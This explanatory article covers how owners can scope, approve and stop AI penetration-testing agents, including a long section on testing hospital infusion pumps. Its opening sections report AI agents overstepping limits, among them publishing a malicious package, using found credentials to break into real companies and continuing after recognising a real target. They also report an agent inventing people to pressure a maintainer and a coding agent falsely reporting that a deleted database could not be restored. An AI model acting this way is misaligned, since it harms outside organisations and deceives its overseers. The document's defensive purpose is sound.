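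Claude Mythos 5 caused harm in a different way, by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure. Isolation would have prevented this, but a list of permitted addresses might not have, because testers often download tools from PyPI and an owner could easily allow it. The harness would then have had to permit downloads from PyPI but block uploads. An approval gate would probably have worked well. Before publishing anything, the model had tried to get an email account, a phone number and money to pay for the number, and Anthropic thinks a human participant would have realised by then that this was no longer just an exercise.

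An internal research model broke into the third organisation's web application after failing to reach its own target and scanning about 9,000 others. It stopped when it worked out that the system was real. Either an enforced scope or isolation would have blocked the scanning. A gate placed only before exploits would have allowed all the scanning, and preventing the break-in would have depended on the approver asking who owned the application.

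Anthropic believes that a prompt with a clear scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. That may be true, and such a prompt is easy to write. But Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real, so the harness should still enforce the limit. Anthropic has also changed its view of the causes. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed them to operational security and two alignment issues, one of which was motivated reasoning.

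SecurityWeek reports that the first review missed a batch of transcripts containing a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. The model was again in an Irregular environment and had again been told it was offline, so isolation would have prevented this break-in too. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is investigating independently under an agreement with Anthropic that initially runs for eight weeks. In October, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's prior approval, apart from limited redactions.

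Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that a Meta model also reached the internet and compromised an outside organisation in a test run by the same evaluator, Irregular. Irregular attributes every incident disclosed after Anthropic's to the same underlying issue. If so, isolation would have prevented the Meta incident, and an enforced list of internal addresses should have too. An approval gate might have helped, depending on what the approver saw. Irregular also traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of three.

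Google's case became public only in September, although the break-ins happened in May and Irregular told the company about them at the end of July. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) quotes Heather Adkins, a Google vice-president, as saying that the model "guessed credentials to access websites it thought were part of the test". One company shared its name with the fictional target. For the other two, Gemini used credentials it found in public repositories. Google saw no need for public disclosure because the model had done no damage, and says that the model stopped each time. By then it had already logged in, and a scope check has to act at login. An enforced scope or isolation would have prevented all three logins. A reviewer asked to approve any use of found credentials might have noticed the two companies with unfamiliar names, but could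 easily have missed the one whose name matched.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access on purpose. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hard security challenge by seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters and had not told the agents to avoid real people. Some prompts also contained errors that made the task look impossible by the intended route.

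In the worst incident, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

Full isolation would have prevented all of this, but the agents needed the internet to download tools. A scope that listed only addresses would have been too loose, because the site that hosts the tools also accepts contributions. An action-level gate on anything the agent publishes or sends to a stranger would have fit best. The maintainer in effect served as that gate without agreeing to it. AISI now plans finer network controls and live monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions.

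These cases also show why having someone watch isn't enough. Six break-ins in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, and Irregular says the incidents usually came late in a run, after hundreds of turns. Nobody can stay alert for an event that rare. AISI found a far higher rate, ten runs in 122, but it counted any unsanctioned action, and its agents had open internet access and a very hard task.

A commissioned test has to let the agent reach a live system, so the closest it can get to full isolation is a firewall outside the harness that allows traffic only to the approved addresses. Such a firewall would have caught the mistake in NeuroSploit, where the harness's own check was missing. A firewall can also fail, as OpenAI's isolation did, so the owner should have both the firewall and the harness check.

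### What the signatory should check

Before signing, the owner's representative should be able to answer yes to each of these questions.

1. Do I have authority over every system on the list, or written consent from whoever does?
2. Has someone confirmed who owns each address from a contract or cloud account, and not just from its name?
3. Does the list name exact hosts, and does it say what is off limits?
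4. Does it state the most serious action allowed on each system, and which actions need a further approval?
5. Does it say whether the agent may use credentials it finds, contact people or publish anything?
6. Have I seen the scope as the harness will enforce it, and does it match the document I am signing?
7. Has the testing firm shown that the harness and the firewall both refuse a target outside the scope?
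8. Do the start and end times include a time zone, and can someone stop the test throughout?

Answering the sixth question takes a few minutes if the harness can print its grant, as NeuroSploit can. This check is the signatory's only chance to catch a mistyped address before the agent uses it.

The approval of a target covers only the facts that the signatory checked. If any of those facts changes, the harness should stop work on that target until the owner approves it again.

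| Event | Why the old approval no longer covers it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| A new address appears, or an approved name points to a new machine | Nobody has confirmed who owns it | Hold the target and send its address and apparent owner to the signatory |
| An approved page redirects to another site | The owner of the first site may not control the second | Check the destination as a new target before following the redirect |
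| A system changes owner | The signatory can no longer consent for it | Revoke the permission and get the new owner's signature |
| The testing window expires | The owner agreed to the risk only during those hours | Stop new actions, close open sessions and ask for a new window |

The harness can detect three of these by itself, but not a change of owner, because the address may stay the same after a company sells a division or a cloud provider gives a released address to another customer. Irregular now recommends rechecking the names in its scenarios before each run, since someone can register a matching domain at any time. A client should also recheck its target list before each run, especially if weeks have passed since the signature.

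Reapproval doesn't have to stop the whole test. If the agent finds twelve new subdomains overnight, the harness can hold them, continue testing the approved systems and send the owner one request in the morning. Choosing when the token expires is harder. A 10-hour window limits the damage from a forgotten or stolen token, but someone would have to be awake to renew it during a 15-hour run.

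## Approving an exploit on a live system

A signed scope determines which systems the agent may attack, but not whether a particular exploit is worth the risk while customers are using the system. Suppose an energy company commissions a test of its customer portal, and the agent finds signs of an SQL injection weakness on the page where customers search their invoices. The agent proposes an exploit to confirm it.

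### From proposal to result

The exploit goes through the gate in six steps.

1. The agent proposes a search request that would show whether one customer can read another customer's invoices.
2. The harness corrects and completes the command, then classifies it by fixed rules. Because the command could expose personal data, the harness holds it.
3. The harness computes a fingerprint of the finished command, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and sends the approver an approval request.
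4. The approver refuses the request, allows it or allows it with conditions.
5. The harness checks that the approval is still valid and that the relevant facts have not changed, then runs the command once.
6. The harness records the response, and someone on the owner's side confirms that the portal still works and its data is intact.

The approver may want to give an answer other than yes or no. Sato's individual draft at the IETF, an internet standards body, lists approval with constraints, redirection, termination and deferral among the possible decisions. In the portal example, the approver might allow the exploit only after the evening billing run. If a condition changes the command, such as by lowering the row limit, the command gets a new fingerprint, and the approver should see the final version before it runs.

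The last step should not rely on the agent's own report. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* describe the coding agent that deleted a live database in 2025 and reported that a rollback was impossible, though a restore worked. The slides recommend a receipt for every action, comparing its predicted and observed effects. For the portal, the receipt would include the number of rows returned, the response time and the result of a normal invoice search afterwards.

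### A good request and a poor one

AWS warns that approval is a formality when the reviewer sees only the proposed action, without the reasoning, data sources or consequences. It recommends storing the full context where the reviewer can open it and putting the main decision factors first. The two example requests below concern the same suspected weakness, and their details are invented.

| Field | Good request | Poor request |
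|---|---|---|
| Target | Invoice search on portal.example.com (203.0.113.20), live. The payment page uses the same database. | Customer portal |
| Evidence so far | Two harmless searches that should match gave different results in five of five attempts. Responses attached. Not yet proven. | Critical SQL injection confirmed |
| Purpose | Find out whether one customer can read another's invoices. If refused, the report will list the weakness as suspected. | Validate the finding |
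| Exact action | While logged in as test customer A, send one search request for a single invoice of test customer B. Full command attached, fingerprint 7c1e. | Exploit the weakness and assess its impact |
| Expected effect | The portal returns one invoice containing invented data. Nothing changes. | Read-only, low risk |
| Worst case | The portal returns real customers' invoices, or the search reads the whole table and delays payments. | None expected |
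| Rate limit | One request, no retries, and no other testing of the portal until it finishes | Standard |
| Undo step | No change to reverse. The database administrator on duty can cancel the search. Nobody can undo a disclosure, but the harness will mask the response and alert the privacy officer. | Not needed |
| Must still be true | Portal version 4.2, normal response times, no billing run | Left out |
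| Expiry | 15 minutes after approval, one use | End of the test |

The word "confirmed" might be the only outright lie in the poor request. The action may well be read-only, but "assess its impact" could cover downloading every invoice, and the approver can't tell that a slow search would also hold up payments.

The agent sends its query through a web page, so if the harness times out after ten seconds, it closes only its own connection, and the database may keep searching. For the undo step, the request therefore has to name someone on duty at the time who can cancel the search on the database itself.

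The harness should fill in the approval request's target, command, limits and expiry from its own records. The model can draft the purpose and summarise the evidence in text labelled as model-written. Its summary may repeat a false claim from the target. The benchmark *ATOBench* (2026), which studies how testing agents verify weaknesses when the target misleads them, instructs agents to treat every response as untrusted evidence. It also requires a concrete request and response before an agent labels a finding verified.

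The layout can also steer the approver. The software engineer jorgeraad (2026), in *Disclosure and Mitigation of AI Influence on Operator Decisions*, points out that a log can record an approval without recording that the safer option was hard to see. His proposal, which OWASP accepted as non-binding advice, recommends that no answer be preselected and that refusal be displayed as prominently as approval. It also suggests requiring a typed confirmation for the most severe actions and logging whether the approver made an active choice or clicked the default.

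### Why the approval covers one exact action

Suppose the approver allows the request for one test invoice, and the agent then decides that a hundred invoices would make stronger evidence. The target, purpose and weakness are the same, but the possible harm is much greater. If the approval covered the goal of proving the weakness, the harness would let the larger request through. With a fingerprint, the harness detects that the new command differs from the approved one and holds the new command.

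The fingerprint has to cover everything about the command that affects the outcome, including the account, the settings and any file it loads. Even then, a matching fingerprint shows only that the command is the same, and the portal may have changed since the approver looked at it. If the billing run starts five minutes after the approval, a search that was harmless when approved could delay thousands of bills.

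UT Austin ties each approval to an exact effect and system state. Its sample approval includes the approver's identity, a fingerprint, a 15-minute expiry and a one-time value that prevents reuse. The program checks the recorded conditions again immediately before execution. If any have changed, it stops, reports what it observed and prepares a new request without running it.

This makes the approver repeat some work, especially on a busy system where conditions change often. The request should list only conditions that would alter the decision. For example, the portal's version matters, but the number of customers logged in matters only above some limit.

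Refusals should be broader than approvals. If a refusal covered only one fingerprint, the agent could change one character of the exploit and ask again. The harness should apply each refusal to any exploit of the same weakness on the same target until the approver reopens the question.

### Who approves and who must not

As with the scope, the person with authority to approve the exploit may not know the system well enough to question the worst case. The database administrator could therefore check the technical details before the manager responsible for the portal accepts the risk.

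The testing firm's staff should check that the exploit makes sense, but they shouldn't approve it on the owner's behalf, because they want the test to succeed and the owner's customers bear most of the harm if it goes wrong. The agent must not approve its own request, and another model that reads the same material shouldn't approve it either. UT Austin recommends approval by two people for irreversible actions, but this helps only if the second person examines the request independently.

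OWASP's draft standard for these agents requires an authority delegation matrix, which in practice could be a short table of who may approve what and who replaces them. The owner should fill it in before the run, since a qualified deputy is hard to find late at night.

### When nobody answers

The agent should treat an unanswered request as a refusal. UT Austin's rule is that a program must never treat an operator's unavailability as implied permission. If silence counted as approval, exploits would be most likely to run without review at night and on holidays, when fewer people could respond to an outage.

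The harness needs one limit on how long it waits for an answer and another on how long an approval stays valid. For the portal, it might wait an hour for the manager and another hour for a deputy, then refuse the request. Once someone approves, the approval expires after 15 minutes. When no one answers, AWS suggests notifying secondary reviewers, escalating to management or falling back on a safe default, which is usually to block the action. Escalating to management is the weakest of these options if the manager has the authority to approve but has never heard of the database.

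CodeWall, a vendor of testing agents, gives approvers 24 hours to respond and cancels the whole run if they don't. This is safe but wasteful if the agent has other approved work. Refusing only the exploit would let the agent continue that work. A long wait also makes the evidence stale, so an approver who answers after 23 hours should see the portal's current state.

### One action or a sequence

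Vendors let owners choose how much each approval covers. CodeWall can require approval before the exploitation phase begins. Strobes offers one mode in which a person reviews every proposed action, and another in which agents work without step-by-step approval but still pause at high-impact steps. A single approval for the whole exploitation phase is a standing approval, because the approver allows exploits that the agent hasn't written yet.

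Approving every request separately can be just as unhelpful. Some database weaknesses reveal an answer only in small pieces, so the agent may need 60 nearly identical requests to prove one fact. An approver who sees them one by one learns nothing new after the first few.

A fair compromise is to approve a sequence of requests if the agent can describe all of it in advance. The agent would submit a fixed template, the one value that changes, the maximum number of requests and the conditions for stopping. The harness would count the requests and stop at the first unexpected response. A step that depends on what the agent discovers needs its own approval, so an agent approved to read a password from the database would need a second approval to log in with it.

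The owner should also make sure that a convenience setting can't switch the gate off. *PegasusAI Studio* describes a scientific computing platform that, at its default level, prompts the user before submitting a workflow even if they have turned off confirmations for routine commands.

### The emergency stop

An exploit can slow the portal even when approving it was a good decision. The Cloud Security Alliance calls for a real-time emergency stop, and the lowest tier of OWASP's draft standard requires that people can stop a platform immediately. OWASP doesn't certify products and accepts self-assessment, so the owner should test the emergency stop before the run.

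A useful stop makes the harness refuse new commands from the main agent and every sub-agent, end running commands and cancel outstanding approvals. The harness also saves its current state so people can see what was unfinished. A firewall outside the harness blocks the agent's traffic in case the harness has frozen. The team then revokes any passwords or sessions the agent acquired.

OWASP lists an immediate kill switch and a pause that preserves the agent's state as separate requirements. A pause lets the current command finish, which may be better if stopping halfway would leave a setting partly changed. The kill switch is for cases where finishing could do more damage than stopping. The approval request should state what happens if someone interrupts the action.

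Anyone on either team should be able to stop the agent, including people who can't approve exploits. A needless stop usually wastes some time, but the owner could lose the portal if nobody stops the agent when necessary. Restarting it should require an approver.

People are also slow compared with the agent. An agent working at the pace Dhakal and colleagues measured for GPT-5.5 makes about a dozen tool calls in the half minute someone might need to notice a problem and press the button. The harness should therefore stop automatically when the portal's response time or error rate passes a set limit. OWASP also lists an external watchdog, a monitor that runs outside the platform.

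### Trying the exploit on a replica first

An agent can make some of its mistakes on a replica instead of the live system. *Automation-Exploit* (Andreucci and Castiglione, 2026) describes a system that does this for memory-corruption weaknesses, which let an attacker overwrite part of a running program's memory. A slightly wrong exploit for such a weakness often crashes the program.

The system first tries to copy the program file from the target. If it succeeds, it builds an isolated replica and sends the same unusual network inputs to both machines. Their replies must match, including error codes and whether the connection stays open. The system also matches the software library the program depends on. Agents then develop the exploit against the replica. After each crash, the system reads the program's final state, starts a fresh copy and gives the agents the details for their next attempt.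 Once the exploit works reliably on the replica, the system sends it to the live target.

The researchers tested the system in eight scenarios, three of which involved replicas.

| Program | Crashes on the replica in each run | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Brainpan, a public practice program | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Custom Linux program | 1, 6, 2 | 9 |
| Custom Windows program | 1, 4 | 5 |

All five runs on the custom programs crashed the replica at least once. The same attempts would probably have taken down a live service. Even from so few runs, this is fairly strong evidence for rehearsing memory-corruption exploits, because the crashes happened repeatedly on both programs.

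Creating the replicas took 29.5 minutes, or 2.9% of the total time across all eight scenarios. Five scenarios needed no replica, so that percentage understates the share of time spent in the three that did. Even there, a delay of about ten minutes per scenario does less harm than an outage. Developing the exploit took additional time.

The results come from a preprint under review. The experiments ran on an isolated laboratory network without active firewall defences, and Andreucci and Castiglione did not run competing systems for comparison. Their replicas share the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, so they can't safely reproduce attacks on the kernel.

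The system moves from the replica to the live target without human approval. An owner could put an approval gate at that point, with the rehearsal results attached to the request. Copying the program file is also an action on the live system and may need separate approval. In a commissioned test, the owner can avoid that step by supplying the program.

*Automation-Exploit* would not have built a replica for the customer portal, because it handles web weaknesses directly on the target. The energy company could use its own test copy of the portal. If that copy holds 2,000 invoices and the live database holds 40 million, a search that finishes instantly on the copy could still block payments on the live portal. Checking that both systems give the same replies to a few probes wouldn't reveal the difference. The test copy may also lack the live firewall, the link to the payment company and the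 customers using the portal at the time.

Copying the live database would make the rehearsal more realistic, but it would put real customer records on a less protected system. Using a similar number of invented records is safer. Even after a successful rehearsal, the request should list the remaining differences between the rehearsal system and the live one so that the approver can judge which ones matter.

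### Stopping before exploitation

Sometimes the evidence already justifies a repair. For example, if the agent finds an outdated program with a known weakness and the supplier offers a patch, the owner can install the patch without first proving that an attacker could get in.

A rough calculation helps with less obvious cases. Suppose a developer can fix the portal's weakness for $400, and the team is 90% sure the weakness is real. Fixing it without proof wastes $40 on average, which is less than the $50 cost of the review in the earlier example. If the fix is a $20,000 rewrite and the team is only 50% sure, proof could save up to $10,000 on average. The exploit might then be worth requesting, if its worst case is acceptable. The calculation doesn't account for the fact that proof can also show how urgently the owner needs to act.

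Stopping is also right if the worst case is unacceptable and neither a replica nor a technical limit can rule it out. Andreucci and Castiglione report that commercial platforms such as Pentera and NodeZero stop before exploiting memory-corruption weaknesses because doing so could cause outages, and that in other cases they use harmless actions to demonstrate access. In its *Safety Framework for Autonomous Offensive Security Agents*, Sprocket Security asks for explicit limits on how deeply an agent may exploit a weakness and how destructive its methods may be.

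Owners sometimes resist this because an unproven finding is easier to dismiss. A developer may reasonably ask why two odd search results should delay a release. The tester can often strengthen the case without attacking the live portal by reading the code behind the search page or reproducing the fault on the test copy.

The reporting rules must allow for findings that the agent was not permitted to confirm. Strobes reports a finding only after a proof-of-concept exploit has confirmed it, and credits this rule with keeping false positives close to zero. Applied strictly, the rule would leave a serious weakness out of the report because the approver sensibly refused the exploit. The energy company should instead receive the finding marked as suspected, with the evidence and the reason the test stopped.

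## Approving tests on clinical systems

A clinical system is one on which patient care depends, such as an infusion pump, a monitor or the patient record. If a scan slows a monitor, a nurse may miss a falling pulse, whereas an exploit that slows the energy company's portal delays customers' invoices. Hospitals must therefore require approval for some actions that other owners let run freely, even port scans, and some of the approvers must be people who know the patients.

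### Why an ordinary test can endanger patients

Many medical devices have modest processors and fragile network software. A scanner contacts thousands of numbered ports on a device to learn which services it runs. In a SYN scan, it starts a connection to each port but never completes it. Office computers usually cope with this. Rapid7's *Medical Device Security, Part 1* (2019), written by a former hospital security analyst, warns that some medical devices handle SYN scans badly and that others fail because the scan is too fast. Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, describes flaws that let certain traffic patterns make a pump unresponsive. An agent that sends malformed input could produce such a pattern by accident.

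Old software makes this worse. According to Security Affairs, an infusion pump lasts eight to ten years on average, and 52% of the pumps in one large analysis had two weaknesses that became public in 2019. *Cybersecurity vulnerability analysis of medical devices purchased by national health services* found that weaknesses became public 3.2 years after purchase on average, so a device with no known flaws when a hospital buys it can have several during its years of use. The study also describes an infusion pump whose designers guarded against memory faults but assumed that all data from the network was trustworthy.

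A hospital network connects many of these devices, so one scan can affect several patients. Asimily's *Medical Device Security for 405(d) HICP Cybersecurity Framework Compliance*, a vendor's summary of US government guidance, gives a figure of 5 to 14 devices per bed, or 100 to 280 on a 20-bed ward. The US FDA's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) gives the example of bedside monitors all restarting at once, with too few staff to watch every patient.

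The hospital often doesn't control the equipment. A SANS paper on clinical settings calls the standard process for managing vulnerabilities "largely inapplicable" there, partly because vendors own and manage some systems and some hardware is regulated. An IT team may have no administrator account on a scanner or monitor and no way to repair it if a test goes wrong.

Finally, patient care can't always pause for a restart the way office work can. A patient whose blood pressure depends on a continuous drug infusion may not be able to wait for a pump to restart.

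### How strong the evidence is

The best-documented interruption of care came from an antivirus scan rather than a penetration test. On 8 February 2016, the screen showing a patient's readings went black during a heart catheterisation at a US hospital. The patient remained sedated for about five minutes while staff restarted the application, and the team then completed the procedure (HIPAA Journal, 2016). Techdirt's *Heart Surgery Stalled For Five Minutes Thanks To Errant Anti-Virus Scan* adds that the antivirus software ran every hour and had frozen access to data the application needed. Merge, the application's manufacturer, said the hospital had ignored its instructions to exclude certain folders from scans. Merge had an interest in blaming the hospital, but the case still shows that a routine security task can interrupt a procedure when nobody checks it against the clinical schedule.

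The hospital evidence is weaker for network scans. A Rapid7 article reports that an Nmap scan, which lists the devices and services on a network, took down a well-known hospital's paging system. Doctors and nurses in different rooms couldn't contact each other for 20 minutes. The article doesn't name the hospital, so readers can't check the story, although a company that sells scanning software has little reason to invent a story about scans causing harm.

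Better measurements come from tests of industrial controllers, which, like many medical devices, run a fixed program on modest hardware for years. In the laboratory tests of *A Taxonomy for Contrasting Industrial Control Systems Asset Discovery Tools* (2022), an Nmap scan with certain options put one controller into a failure state that required a power cycle to clear. Another device failed in the same way under a scanning technique that several tools use. The first controller's vendor couldn't reproduce the failure and said the product had reached the end of its life.

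*Analysis of Industrial Device Architectures for Real-Time Operations under Denial of Service* (2020) measured how regularly controllers completed their work cycles during an Nmap scan. Single-core controllers had some irregular cycles, although the average didn't change, while dual-core controllers showed no extra irregularity. A hospital that checked only a device's average response could therefore miss a brief but dangerous delay, and a good result for one model is weak evidence about another with a different design.

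Even a ping sweep, which only checks each address for a device, can disrupt equipment. Sandia National Laboratories (2005) describes a sweep during which a nine-foot robotic arm on standby swung halfway round, and another that froze a chip factory's control system and destroyed $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. These cases are more than twenty years old and involve no medical equipment, but they may still be relevant because hospitals also keep old equipment in use.

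None of these cases involved a penetration test that injured a patient. An expert named Sparnon told Medical Xpress (2022) that there were no reports of patient harm from a hack, and that physically damaged pumps were a much more concrete danger. The absence of reports is weak evidence of safety, though, because overworked staff often replace a faulty device without investigating why it failed, according to an opinion piece from HIT Consultant (2020). If a scan freezes a pump at night, the nurse may fetch another one, and the security team may never hear about it.

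The evidence therefore shows that scans can stop fragile equipment, but not how often this happens in hospitals. The benefit of testing live devices is also uncertain. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, cites the health department as saying that available data on hospital incidents do not show that attackers have commonly exploited device vulnerabilities. The department still considers these vulnerabilities a serious concern because a compromised device can give an attacker a route to the rest of the network. Hospitals therefore have good reason to test their devices, but not to start with the ones in use.

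### Four settings and the approval each needs

The approval should depend on what the agent can reach. The table sets out four settings.

| Setting | Main danger | Who approves | How much the agent can then do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinical AI model, offline, on stored data | Disclosure of patient records | Privacy officer and the model's owner | All queries on the approved data |
| A device on a bench | The device returns to a ward damaged or altered | Clinical engineering and the security lead | Almost anything, including attempts to crash it |
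| A replica of the hospital network | A hidden link to the live network, or false confidence | The system owner and the security lead | Scans and exploits inside the replica |
| A live system in use | Interrupted care | All six people described below | Only the listed actions, within tested limits |

An agent that audits a clinical AI model offline, such as a model that predicts sepsis from stored records, can't stop an infusion pump. But the privacy officer still needs to know which records the agent will read, whether they identify patients, and whether another company hosts the agent's model. The test harness should have no connection to the live patient record. Under those conditions, a standing approval can cover thousands of queries.

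An agent can also learn a lot from a device's documentation. *Leveraging MDS2 and SBOM data for LLM-assisted vulnerability analysis of medical devices* (Stein, Pilgermann and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reads the manufacturer's standard security form and the list of the device's software components. It matches these against public databases of weaknesses and exploits to assemble possible attack paths. The researchers ran their model tests in isolated environments with no network and have yet to validate the results in the real world, so a hospital should treat each path as unproven and test it on a bench.

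The agent should be free to break things on a test bench, because nobody depends on the device there. The FBI recommends a vulnerability scan before a hospital connects any new medical device to its operating network, and Rapid7 also recommends testing devices when they come out of service for maintenance. Before the test, someone has to check that the device is isolated from live systems. A pump that still reports to the live management server, for example, is not isolated. Rapid7's *Medical Device Security, Part 2* (2019) lists questions to ask first, including whether the test system connects to any live components and how to back up and restore the device.

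A replica of the network lets the agent practise moving from an office computer to a medical server. The hospital can copy ordinary servers well, but it usually has to simulate the pumps and monitors because their software runs only on the manufacturer's hardware. A simulated pump may survive a scan that would crash a real one, because its programmer didn't reproduce the real pump's flaws. The hospital can improve the replica by connecting a few real devices from the bench. It should also use invented patient records, because the privacy officer has to approve any replica that contains real ones.

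On a live system, the owner can no longer give a standing approval for all scans. Each kind of scan needs a tested speed and a list of permitted devices. A hard limit should stop the agent from ever scanning devices attached to patients, which matches Rapid7's rule. No test result justifies the risk, because the security team can get the same information from an identical device on a bench.

### Who must agree to a live test

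Approving a live test in a hospital takes six people, each of whom knows part of the answer.

| Person | What they can judge | Question they should answer in writing |
|---|---|---|
| System owner | Whether the hospital may authorise the test and can accept its worst outcome | Do I have the authority, and do I accept the remaining risk? |
| Clinical engineering, the team that maintains medical devices | Which devices are present, what state they are in and how to restore them | Are these exact devices out of use, and can we restore them? |
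| Ward or service lead | Whether care can continue if the system fails | Do we have the staff and spare equipment to work without it at this hour? |
| Manufacturer | Limits and failure modes that the manual may leave out | Which actions can damage the device or end its support? |
| Privacy officer | What patient data the agent will see and where the data will go | Is every use and transfer of the data permitted? |
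| Security lead | Whether the test is worth doing and whether the harness enforces its limits | Could we learn this without a live test, and have we tried to break the limits? |

The link between the security lead and clinical engineering is probably the most important. After US authorities warned about vulnerable patient monitors in January 2025, John Riggi, the American Hospital Association's cybersecurity adviser, recommended that security teams work closely with clinical engineers to find the affected devices (AHA, 2025). A security team's own device list often contains only network addresses, which don't show whether a pump is in a cupboard or beside a patient.

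The manufacturer's role is more awkward because it knows the device best but also has a commercial interest in hearing about fewer weaknesses. If the hospital owns the device outright, the manufacturer may have no right to forbid a test, although a service contract may let it withdraw support afterwards. If the manufacturer owns or runs the equipment, testing also requires its consent. If the manufacturer doesn't reply, the hospital can continue with bench tests on devices it owns, but should keep the agent off the live ones.

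Requiring six signatures can make a review less reliable than requiring one if each approver feels less responsible because five others are also checking. Suppose a plan contains one serious hazard and all six people review the whole plan. If each has an independent 50% chance of spotting the hazard, they will all miss it less than 2% of the time. If each relies on the others and reads so quickly that the chance falls to 10%, they will all miss it 53% of the time. One careful reviewer with an 80% chance of spotting it would miss it only 20% of the time.

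The remedy is to have each person sign a specific fact instead of the whole plan. If clinical engineering signs that six pumps with listed serial numbers are out of use, that statement is either true or false, and everyone knows who made it. The system owner then makes the final decision and remains responsible for it. The others can't outvote a refusal, so if the ward lead says the ward can't cope, the test is postponed.

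Some hazards can still be missed because recognizing them requires knowledge from two specialties. For example, the security lead may know that a scan could restart the management server, while only the ward lead knows that the pumps sound an alarm when the server goes offline. The six can find such hazards by going through the plan together in a half-hour meeting. This takes three hours of staff time in total, which is reasonable once per test but impossible for every command. On the day of the test, one delegate of the system owner can answer the agent's individual requests as usual, while clinical engineering and the ward lead can still stop the test.

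### Testing a network segment that holds infusion pumps

Suppose a hospital has 120 infusion pumps of one model on the same network segment as the server that manages them. The security lead wants an agent to find out whether an intruder on the office network could reach the pumps and change their settings.

The request should break this question into parts, because most of it doesn't require a live pump. The agent can test pumps for weaknesses on a bench and attack a copy of the management server. It needs the live segment only to check whether the firewall separates that segment from the office network and whether the installed pumps have the same settings as those on the bench.

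The bench test comes first, and Rapid7's *Medical Device Security, Part 3* (2019) shows how much it can reveal. The article describes a fictional hospital but uses the profiles of real pumps and weaknesses that researchers had found in them. A SYN scan made one pump's web service stop responding, as did a slower SYN scan. After a restart, a scan that completed every connection worked normally and found four services. The team then ran a vulnerability scanner with ten checks at a time, and all four services stopped. Trouble started at about seven simultaneous checks, so the team set a limit of five.

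These results would be hard to guess. Slowing the port scan made no difference, but reducing the number of simultaneous checks solved the second problem. Telling the agent to "scan gently" would not have protected this pump.

In our example, clinical engineering takes two pumps for each installed software version out of maintenance. Each pump runs saline through a flow meter during the test, because a pump can keep delivering fluid after its web service has stopped, or deliver it at the wrong rate while the web service looks normal. The engineer also tests the alarms. The harness then applies the measured limits to all the sub-agents combined.

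Pumps that pass a bench test may still fail in the live test. If the pumps survive 60 scans, the rule of thumb used earlier for harmless runs puts the true failure rate below 5% with 95% confidence, but a 5% rate would mean six failures across 120 pumps. The hospital would need more than 360 clean scans before it could expect fewer than one failure. This calculation also assumes that failures are independent, and pumps that share a software fault may all fail together. The live test should therefore start with one pump and involve only a few.

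The next step is passive discovery. A network switch copies the segment's traffic to a recorder that can't send anything, and the agent studies the recording. Asimily's *Securing Healthcare* calls this the safest starting point because many connected devices respond badly to active scans. The agent then compares what it finds with clinical engineering's inventory. NIST's *Securing Wireless Infusion Pumps in Healthcare Delivery Organizations* lists the lack of an inventory among the main weaknesses in pump security.

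Passive discovery can also show that the map is wrong. In Rapid7's account, the team found pumps on the hospital's main network because the sockets in some patient rooms had the wrong labels. The regular security scans had probably been disrupting them. Nurses had noticed that the pumps were unreliable on the network, but they knew how to use them offline and hadn't reported the problem. If our hospital finds misplaced devices like these, it should move them before the agent scans anything, including the office network.

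A pump that is switched off or idle may send no traffic, so the hospital records traffic for a full week and someone also walks the wards to look for devices the recording missed. The recordings may contain patients' names and prescriptions, so the privacy officer approves where the hospital stores them and decides whether the agent's model may read them.

Clinical engineering then removes six pumps from patient use and gives the ward replacements. An idle pump on a shelf isn't safe to test, because a nurse may connect it to a patient halfway through the scan. The six pumps are labeled and kept in a locked room. The approval request lists their serial numbers and network hardware identifiers, since an IP address can later pass to a different pump. The network team sets rules on the switch so that the agent's traffic can reach only those six pumps on the segment. If the switch can't do this,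 the live test waits for one that can.

The management server is harder to test because all the pumps in use depend on it and the hospital can't take it out of service for an afternoon. The agent may check from the office network whether the firewall blocks access to the server. It runs any heavier tests on the replica.

The ward lead chooses the time of the test. A quiet weekday afternoon, with an extra nurse and a clinical engineer present and no major operations planned, may be safer than 2 a.m. IT departments like to work at 2 a.m. because a failure then disturbs few office staff, but a ward has fewer nurses at that hour to check pumps by hand. The approval lasts two hours, and the owner can't extend it without asking the ward again.

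During the window, the agent scans one pump and waits ten minutes while the engineer checks it. It then scans two more, and finally all six. If it finds that a factory password from the bench also works here, it sends a separate approval request for one login on one withdrawn pump. Everyone agrees in advance which events will stop the test.

| Event | Who or what detects it | Response |
|---|---|---|
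| A withdrawn pump loses a service, changes its flow or sounds an alarm | The clinical engineer and the flow meter | Stop the test and keep the pump for investigation |
| The management server takes twice as long as usual to respond | A monitor outside the harness | Stop automatically |
| A pump in use loses its connection or sounds an unexplained alarm | A nurse or the management server | Stop the test and switch to the manual fallback |
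| The agent tries to reach an address that isn't on the list | The firewall | Stop automatically and call the security lead |
| An emergency begins on the ward, or an observer has to leave | The ward lead | Stop, even if the test is going well |

The agent can't be the only means of detecting failures, because a crashed pump and an unplugged one may look the same over the network. Nurses also need to know that the test is happening. Otherwise they may treat an odd alarm as an ordinary fault and miss an important warning that the test is causing problems.

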